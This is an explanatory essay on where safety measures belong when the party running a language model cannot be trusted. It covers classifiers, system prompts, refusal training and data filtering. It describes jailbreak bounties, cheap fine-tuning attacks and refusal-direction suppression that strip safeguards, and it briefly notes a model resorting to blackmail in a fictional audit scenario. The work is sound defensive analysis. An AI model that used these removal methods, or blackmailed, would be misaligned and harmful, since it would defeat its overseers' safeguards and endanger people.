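# Where safety should live in an AI system when the deployer cannot be trusted

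## What it means not to trust the deployer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from huge collections of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Some answers would be dangerous, such as working help with a biological weapon, so the companies that train the models add safeguards. They can put a filter around the model to block dangerous requests, train the model to decline them, or keep it from learning the subject in the first place. The choice between these safeguards matters most when the party running the model does not want them.

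The developer trains the model and chooses its original safeguards. The deployer runs the model, for its own purposes or as a service to others. The user asks the questions. One company often fills two of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. A bank that runs another company's model on its helpline is only a deployer.

Most safeguards were developed to stop a hostile user. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of hosted language models. It observes that research on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, assumes "a malicious user and an honest provider", where the provider is the party that hosts the model. Plans for managing risk often make a similar assumption. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight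 AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for models that anyone can download. It points out that many existing protocols need a developer who can still restrict access to the model, monitor its use, or withdraw it.

That is reasonable when the developer runs its own model, because the developer has little motive to sabotage protections it chose and paid for. It is much less reasonable when somebody else runs the model.

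### From training text to an answer

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Pretraining data filtering is therefore done just before this stage, when the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns from them.

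A pretrained model continues harmful text as readily as harmless text. The developer then trains it on sample conversations and on ratings of its own responses until it behaves like an assistant. Refusal training is part of this stage. It teaches the model to decline harmful requests, so it changes the model's propensity, or what it tends to do, rather than what it is able to do.

Data filtering and refusal training both shape the model's weights. The other two safeguards are added later, when the deployer loads the weights onto a server and builds a system around them. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's messages. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Both are external safeguards because they run alongside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly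 capable open-weight AI systems* makes much the same distinction between defences that are hard to separate from the model and "scaffolding" that anyone running it can remove.

The model receives a user's question together with the system prompt and writes an answer or a refusal, drawing on the knowledge and habits it acquired in training. Whoever runs the server decides whether a classifier checks the question before it reaches the model, and whether one checks the response before it reaches the user.

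### How much the deployer controls

Deployers differ in how much access they have to the model. Some can only give it instructions, while others have the entire model on their own disks.

| What the deployer has | Classifier | System prompt | Refusal training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Out of reach | Can rewrite it | Can only try to prompt around it | Can only supply missing facts in a prompt |
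| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Out of reach | Can rewrite it | Can weaken it, if the training examples pass the developer's checks | Can add some knowledge, subject to the same checks |
| A hosted copy under contract | Depends on the contract | Can usually rewrite it | Can prompt around it; retraining depends on the contract | Can supply missing facts; retraining depends on the contract |
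| The weights | Can leave it switched off | Can delete it | Can train it away | Can try to teach the missing subject |

When a deployer only writes the system prompt, the model and its classifiers stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can close the deployer's account.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, lets the deployer change more. In a fine-tuning service, the deployer uploads examples, and the developer trains and hosts a private version of the model. The weights stay with the developer, but the deployer's examples can alter the safety training stored in them. Zhou and colleagues list the removal of safety training among the typical aims of hostile customers of these services, and Tse and colleagues concede that such services can override the guardrails of hosted models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench*,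 a study of how well safeguards withstand modification, that a company running the fine-tuning can intervene during the training or repair the model afterwards. The developer can do neither when the deployer downloads the weights and fine-tunes them independently.

Banks, hospitals and government agencies often want a model on infrastructure that they control or audit themselves. The contract then determines who can access what. The US Department of War has dealt with two developers on very different terms. It had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had almost no control over that copy. It could not read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The monitor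 on Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and could not block anything. Whatever Anthropic had trained into the model remained in the department's copy, but its ban on certain uses was, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit".

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal in which the model runs only in the cloud and OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers. The department gets no version without safety training and no copy for devices in the field. This is OpenAI's own account, published during a public dispute about whose protections were better. But if the account is accurate, the department cannot switch off the classifiers, even if it comes to object to them.

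A deployer that holds a model's weights can use the model without anyone's permission. Deployers most often get the weights by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights.

### Careless and adversarial deployers

A start-up that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service chats may only want a better helpdesk, but the extra training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues warn that harmless, commonly used datasets have had this effect. Hossain and colleagues classify it as accidental tampering. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering) that weakens its safeguards, whether intentional or not.

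If the start-up tests only the helpdesk afterwards, it may never find out. A checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes boxes for repeating the safety tests after further training and a reminder that safety properties do not automatically carry over to derivatives of a model. Even a safeguard that is easy to remove is worth having with a deployer like this, because the start-up will not go out of its way to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute makes this argument for releasing filters with open models, saying that they still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse even though anyone can disable them.

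An adversarial deployer wants to remove the safeguard and will use money, time or skill to do so. Criminals are the clearest example. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Terrorist groups are another concern. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the CTC at West Point, discusses a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism in which open-weight models altered to stop refusing had almost no guardrails left.

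Such deployers are probably a small minority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to strip a model of its safeguards, and it focuses on the few who are highly motivated.

A government customer is harder to classify as an untrusted deployer, and in one dispute the government saw the developer as the party that couldn't be trusted. In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and early in 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation. A month later an appeals court in Washington, considering a different rule, decided 2–1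 for the Pentagon. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to not perform work the contract allowed.

"Adversarial" describes what a deployer wants done with a safeguard, and the deployer may still have the law or good sense on its side. For example, in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

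### What survival means

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will remove any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removal "sufficiently onerous". How well a safeguard survives therefore depends on how much money, skill and data the deployer needs to remove it, and on how much usefulness the model loses in the process.

Money is often the smallest obstacle for a hostile deployer. Some models withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues estimate that running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Costs are higher for the largest models. Just serving one takes substantial computing power, and Tse and colleagues expect the danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

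The same framework sorts people into four tiers by skill. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain and re-engineer a whole system, and well-resourced actors can match a developer's own staff and computing power. But once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. A safeguard that takes rare expertise to remove is therefore hard to defeat the first time but offers little protection after that.

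It is harder to judge how much the need for data limits retraining, and Casper and colleagues leave the question open. Examples that teach a model to comply may be much easier to get than examples that teach it a specialised and dangerous subject.

Removing a safeguard can also damage the model itself. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. Without that condition, a broken model that agrees to everything would look dangerous on a test of refusals, even if it couldn't help anyone. Tamper resistance usually means how much effort a safeguard withstands before it fails while the model stays useful. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build in enough tamper resistance to be a real barrier to misuse.

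### A company and a downloaded model

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that comes with all four safeguards. The developer filtered documents on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained the model to refuse questions on the subject. The download also includes a cautious system prompt and a classifier to run beside the model. The company wants the answers that these safeguards block. It has a few competent engineers and a modest budget, and nobody at the company will object.

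Models much like this one exist. One is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model to screen out hazardous biosecurity material, cut several biology datasets roughly in half, and trained the model to refuse certain unsafe requests. OpenAI also planned for deployers like the company here. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

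Developers publish weights for good reasons. Outside researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can keep its records on its own premises, and small firms can build on work they could never have paid for. These benefits depend on people being able to use and adapt the model without asking the developer, and that same freedom puts the deployer in such a strong position.

A deployer with its own copy of the model can modify that copy without limit. If one attempt to remove the refusals ruins the model, its engineers can start again from the original file, having lost only some time and computing power. A hostile user of a hosted service has to make every attempt where the developer can see it, and risks losing the account.

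Nobody outside the company monitors how it uses the model, either. A developer that serves its own model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and cut people off. Here the company runs the model itself, so the questions and answers never leave its machines. The developer can search public sites for altered versions of its model, but it will not find one that the company keeps private.

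The developer also cannot take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluators then found the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Halting downloads can slow a model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, but existing copies keep working. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but that helps only those who install it, and the deployer in this case would not.

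## Filters and system prompts: safeguards the deployer operates

A classifier can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give. It scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the response, often word by word as the model writes, so the service can cut it off partway through. The deployer chooses a threshold, and the software blocks anything that scores above it.

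*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its own classifiers. The researchers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write both allowed and forbidden requests and responses, added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and fine-tuned other language models to tell the harmful text from the harmless. When a new danger turns up, Anthropic can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they protect.

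Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation. A probe is a classifier that takes much less, because it does only a little arithmetic on the main model's activations, numbers the model already computes as it processes text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs became much longer. New designs solved that problem, but a probe also needs varied training data to work reliably across many kinds of input.

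### What the threshold costs

No threshold blocks every harmful request and lets every harmless one through. For example, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe that looks for signs that someone is using the model Beam for a cyberattack. The US developer Reflection AI released Beam's weights in October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The test used 6,282 recorded sessions of AI agents at work. With the threshold set to interrupt about 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 65.0% of the harmful passages. With it set to interrupt about 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1%.

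The probe does better on whole sessions, because one flagged passage is enough to stop a session. Suppose a service handles 10,000 sessions like these, 10 of them harmful. At the first setting, the probe would catch about 8 of the 10 and interrupt about 98 harmless sessions. At the second setting, it would catch about 9 and interrupt more than 540 harmless ones.

Everyday traffic is easier than this test. The second setting interrupted only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A deployer whose customers are security professionals would probably see many more false alarms than one whose customers build websites, so it would have more reason to raise the threshold.

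The probe also takes some computing power. Alfano and colleagues served Beam to 64 users at once on four graphics processors. Running the probe on one of the same processors cut the model's output by 4.8%. Giving the probe a fifth processor of its own reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the deployer then pays for a quarter more hardware.

### How strong filters are when the deployer wants them

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers against human attackers. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The attackers had a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten questions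 with even half the detail that a model without safeguards provides.

But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. The test also showed that even a well-meaning deployer can run a good classifier badly, because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version to block information on chemical weapons. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. Automated jailbreaks that had succeeded 86% of the time against the model's own refusals succeeded less than 5% of the time against this version. The researchers tested it only with automated attacks. Human attackers are often more inventive, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal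 jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers.

The early classifiers were vulnerable because one saw only the request and the other saw only the response. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material or get the model to answer in coded language. Such tricks often make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, one method cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another cut it only to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably find methods that do less damage. They replaced the input classifier with one that reads the request and response together. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses but raised the cost by half.

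The newest version reduces the computation needed by working in two stages. A probe monitors every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned language model. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation.

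In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, human attackers found one serious weakness in the new system and no universal jailbreak. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system, and at that rate they would have found three or four in the new one. The new system is probably stronger, but one weakness is too small a sample to tell by how much.

Its clean record on universal jailbreaks also offers only limited reassurance. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Other companies' safeguards may also be much weaker than Anthropic's. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports large differences between providers, and several frontier models fell short of its minimal standard.

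A deployer that wants its filter to work can at least repair it. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls.

### When the deployer leaves the filter out

An adversarial deployer can run the model without the classifier, because the two are separate programs. This takes no training or special data, and the model works just as well. Casper and colleagues call such filters "trivial" to disable, which is partly why they left them out of their list of open technical problems for open-weight models. People spent 1,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's newest classifier system, but Anthropic itself could switch it off at any time.

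The image generator Stable Diffusion was an early example. Its developers released the weights in 2022 along with a safety checker, a program that examined each finished image and blanked it out if it looked sexually explicit. The checker ran after the model had generated the image, so anyone running the code on their own computer could skip it.

The checker was also weak when people left it on. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) easily generated disturbing images that got past it, and found that it ignored violence and gore. They had to reverse-engineer the checker to learn this, because its developers had obscured how it worked and documented it poorly. That secrecy made it harder for honest deployers to find and fix the gaps, and did not stop other deployers from leaving the checker out. Rando and colleagues argued that developers should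 make future safety measures fully open and document them properly.

Several developers now publish guard models, which are classifiers with downloadable weights that a deployer can run beside a language model. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy that the deployer supplies. A school or hospital that wants a filter can adapt one of these, which is much easier than building its own. It still has to install the model, pay for computing power and decide what to block.

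Reflection's probe for Beam leaves the deployer with similar work. Instructions are available for connecting it to two common programs for serving models. Doing so seems well worthwhile, because when Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam, the probe cut the estimated share that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, and at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

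But a probe depends even more on the deployer's cooperation than a text filter does. The probe has to read the model's activations. When a deployer runs a downloaded copy of Beam, those exist only on the deployer's machines, so Reflection cannot run the probe from outside.

#### The same model on two services

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, allows a rough comparison of filtered and unfiltered hosting. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in their 2026 *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter in front of the model, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without that filter.

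Moonshot's service refused 70% of a set of harmless prompts, while the unfiltered copy refused 4%. The service refused 98% of harmful prompts, and the unfiltered copy refused 86.5%.

These numbers don't isolate the filter's effect, because Agarwal changed two things at once. K3 reasoned step by step before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other one. For the harmless prompts, the filter is still the likelier explanation, because Moonshot's service returned completely empty replies to most of them, whereas a model that declines a request normally writes a refusal. Agarwal inferred the filter's effect from those empty replies.

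The audit's other differences between the two services are harder to interpret. For example, K3 resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario 4% of the time on Moonshot's service and 22–26% of the time on the other. Reasoning or the filter could account for much of that difference. The audit is also unfinished in places. Its limitations section is blank, and a line in its appendix contradicts the refusal rates in the main text.

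I would not use the audit to measure how much safety Moonshot's filter adds.

Within weeks of K3's release, a customer who disliked that filter could get the same weights from another company without it. K3 still refused most of the harmful prompts there because its refusal training is part of the weights, but a deployer can also remove the refusals with further training.

### Who the system prompt binds

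A system prompt is only text, so it is even easier to change than a filter. A bank might tell its helpline model to discuss only banking. Customers cannot edit that instruction, but they can tell the model to ignore it. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source.

Each message reaches the model labelled with its source. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the company building on the model, then the user's. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a way to train models to follow this kind of ranking. They generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, such as a user asking for a password that the system prompt says to keep secret, and trained the model to respond as if the conflicting request were not there. They also included user requests that fit the system prompt, so that the model would not learn to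 ignore all user requests.

Ranking messages by their labels holds a deployer to the developer's rules only while the developer controls the labels. On OpenAI's service, OpenAI's software assembles the conversation and can put its own rules at the top. A deployer with the weights assembles the conversation itself and can give its own text the highest rank. The model receives the labels as part of the text and cannot check who wrote them. For example, gpt-oss ranks "system" messages above "developer" messages and both above the user's, but a company that runs gpt-oss on its own machines can write all three.

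Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, showed how much a deployer can change through the prompt alone. In February, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts.

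In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Its instructions at the time encouraged it not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. xAI apologised and said the cause was a change to the code and instructions around the bot, independent of the underlying language model.

xAI both develops and deploys Grok, so these incidents do not show one company overriding another's safeguards. But they do show that a deployer can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone who uses it without retraining anything. Training a model to follow its system prompt more reliably does not help here, because the model will follow a bad prompt more reliably too. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but only if the deployer publishes the version it actually uses.

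### Do defaults still matter?

Many deployers, such as a start-up that only wants a better helpdesk, will never change the filter or the system prompt, so any safeguards the developer turns on by default are likely to stay on.

If fine-tuning accidentally weakens the refusals of that start-up's model, a separate text classifier can still block harmful answers, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the classifier. A probe is less certain to keep working. Its developer trained it on one model's activations, which fine-tuning can change, so the start-up would need to test it again.

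The argument depends on whether the filter is on by default, though. Stable Diffusion's checker was, so a deployer who did nothing kept it, but a guard model offered as a separate download is used only by deployers who install it. A developer that wants to protect careless deployers may therefore do more good by including a decent filter in the standard setup than by publishing an excellent one separately.

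Many deployers also never handle the weights. They rent a model from a hosting company, whose default applies to all its customers. A small firm using K3 through the unfiltered service may never have decided against a filter.

If a default filter blocks a large share of harmless requests, even a well-meaning deployer has a reason to remove it or change hosts. The fall in false refusals from Anthropic's prototype to its newest system therefore matters for safety as well as convenience.

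How much a default achieves also depends on the harm. Suppose 95 deployers in 100 keep the filter. That could prevent most of the damage from chatbots giving bad advice to teenagers in distress. The five who remove it matter far more when the concern is a biological weapon, and anyone planning to build one is likely to be among them.

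## Refusal training: a habit stored in the weights

Developers usually follow two steps to teach a model to refuse. They start with example conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. People write some of these, and other models write the rest. Fine-tuning on them adjusts the weights so that the model becomes likely to refuse such requests.

No set of examples covers every request, so the developer also has the model write several responses to the same request, and a person or another model picks the best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these choices, and training pushes the main model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation makes the chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one, without using a second model. Meta used both fine-tuning on examples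 and direct preference optimisation for its Llama 3 models.

The comparisons also have to teach the model when not to refuse. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question, so a rater should prefer an answer over a refusal.

Refusal training stores what the model learns in its weights, so a hosting company that loads the weights gets the refusals too, without installing anything or paying for extra hardware. That is why Kimi K3 still refused most harmful prompts on the service that ran it without Moonshot's filter.

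But a deployer that has downloaded the weights can change them, and refusals turn out to be one of the easiest things to change.

### A thin layer over what the model knows

Several studies have looked inside models to see how refusal training can change what a model tends to do without changing what it can do.

An early clue that fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it came from experiments unrelated to dangerous requests. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Samyak Jain and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks and simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them so that they seemed to lose an ability, such as writing a story with a twist. The ability was usually still there, but fine-tuning had added a small change on top of it that stopped the model from using it, which the researchers called a "wrapper".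 A little more training restored the ability much faster than a model could have learned it from scratch.

These were toy models, so the result only suggested that chatbots might work in a similar way. A year later, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported finding something similar in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

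At each step, the model represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A "direction" here is a pattern of change in which some of these numbers go up and others go down in fixed proportions. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests moved the activations along one such direction and harmless requests did not. The models mostly stopped refusing when the researchers suppressed movement along this direction, and refused even harmless requests when they added it. A deployer with the weights can make the suppression permanent without further training.

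In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues later identified several directions, rather than a single one, that can each control refusal, some of them largely independent of one another. So one direction can be enough to switch refusals off, but the model also represents them elsewhere. This makes it harder for a developer to protect refusals by guarding only one direction. Recent results on a very large model, described below, suggest that any refusals left after removing one direction are not much of an obstacle, even in larger models.

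Another 2025 paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, found that a model has one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. The earlier work had not distinguished the two. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal, so the model answered requests that it still represented internally as harmful.

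Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusals are also shallow in a more literal sense, because safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's response. Once a response is under way, a safety-trained model behaves much more like one without safety training.

### What removal costs

In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Companies have since begun checking the data that customers upload for fine-tuning.

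The checks did not hold up well. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They scored each response from 0 to 100% by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and none scored above 6%. Afterwards, they rarely refused, and all four scored above 80%.

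Such scores can be misleading. In another of their attempts, a version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning before it answered, and its responses were much worse. The researchers noticed only because they read the responses.

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), covered more models, including GPT-4.1. With 100 harmful examples, the researchers got near-maximum scores from models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning. The data checks on OpenAI's models and on Amazon's service, which offered the Claude model, did not prevent this, and Google's service had no such check. A fine-tuning job on these services cost about $50 on average and took one and a half to four hours. For GPT-4.1, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's time.

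Most of the OpenAI models did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, although GPT-4.1 mini got worse. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the harmfulness test measures whether an answer is direct and detailed, but not whether it is correct. Their results therefore show that the models would answer almost any request, but don't establish how useful the answers would be.

The same study found that as few as ten harmful examples could almost entirely remove refusals. The researchers got this result on two small open models, with about 8 billion parameters each, after mixing the ten examples into a much larger set of harmless ones. They did not repeat it on the commercial services, where they used 100 harmful examples. The difference hardly matters to a deployer who wants harmful answers, because they can write or find 100 examples in a day or so. The examples don't have to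 cover the deployer's subject, because the model already contains the relevant knowledge and the training only has to remove its habit of refusing.

A company that runs the fine-tuning can still filter the model's output. *Illusory Safety* points out that a simple filter would have stopped these particular attacks, although nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated ones. A downloaded model has no such filter unless the deployer installs one.

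#### A very large model

Most of these results involve models that are now old or small, but GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI launched in August 2026, is large enough to need data-centre hardware and can carry out parts of a cyberattack by itself. Researchers at Anthropic tested its safeguards in simulated attacks and report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

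*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) discusses the Anthropic results and gives the lowest figure for a cover story in the prompt and the highest for changing the weights. Changing the weights took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

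Vonk notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it competes with Z.AI and does not release its own weights. But the finding is easy to believe, because other people put altered copies of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

These sums are much larger than the 20 cents of 2023, mainly because the model is much bigger, but they are still small for almost any organisation. The company in the earlier example would probably spend more on renting the hardware to run the model for a few months.

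### Losing refusals by accident

A start-up that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service chats doesn't intend to remove the model's refusals. But its examples show an assistant that always helps, so they don't reinforce refusing.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of test requests that drew harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama 2 model. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data restored some, but not all, of the lost safety.

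The damage depends heavily on the data. Luxi He and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on 100 selected harmless examples could make a Llama 2 model comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% for 100 random examples from the same sources. Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths problems, which a person checking the data for dangerous content would have had no reason to remove. When Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned their two small models on harmless text alone, the effect was limited.

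So a deployer can't predict by inspecting its data whether the model will still refuse, and can find out only by testing the model again.

### Why the gap grows with the model

If refusals only hide what a model knows, removing them should matter more in models that know more. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

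They measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they asked each model hundreds of dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and counted how often it complied. For knowledge of biology, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Models rarely refuse its questions because the questions themselves are harmless. They also read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D, so even a model inclined to refuse would produce an answer.

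They then multiplied the two results:

*effective dangerous capability = share of test questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with*

The safety gap is the difference between this number before and after someone removes the safeguards.

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. After refusal was removed, they complied with up to 95%. Their scores on WMDP-Bio barely changed, as the wrapper account predicts. Those scores rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

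Suppose each of those two models complies with 5% of dangerous requests with its safeguards on and 95% once they are removed. The small model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large one's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe with their safeguards on. In the actual tests, most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, apart from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that complied unusually often. A developer who tests only the finished model could therefore release a series of increasingly dangerous models and see no change in the results.

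The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. Guessing at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew no biology but complied 95% of the time would score 0.24. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy and caution that it may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the benign ones on the test. Two model families are also too few to establish a general rule.

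The method used to remove refusals affects how well the model performs afterward. Fine-tuning, whether on harmful or harmless examples, lowered the models' scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in bigger models. Suppressing the refusal direction caused little or no loss, although the researchers could not try it on the largest model. Neither method had lowered the multiple-choice scores. A deployer that fine-tunes clumsily may end up with a worse model, but suppressing the refusal direction is cheaper and does less damage to the model.

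Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that before publishing a model's weights, developers should measure what it can do with its refusals removed. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues go further and say that companies and policymakers should treat releasing any model that customers can fine-tune as releasing an equally capable "evil twin" without safeguards. That seems right for downloadable weights, but it is too strong for a fine-tuning service with a good output classifier, which may keep the altered model's worst answers from reaching the customer.

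### Altered models in circulation

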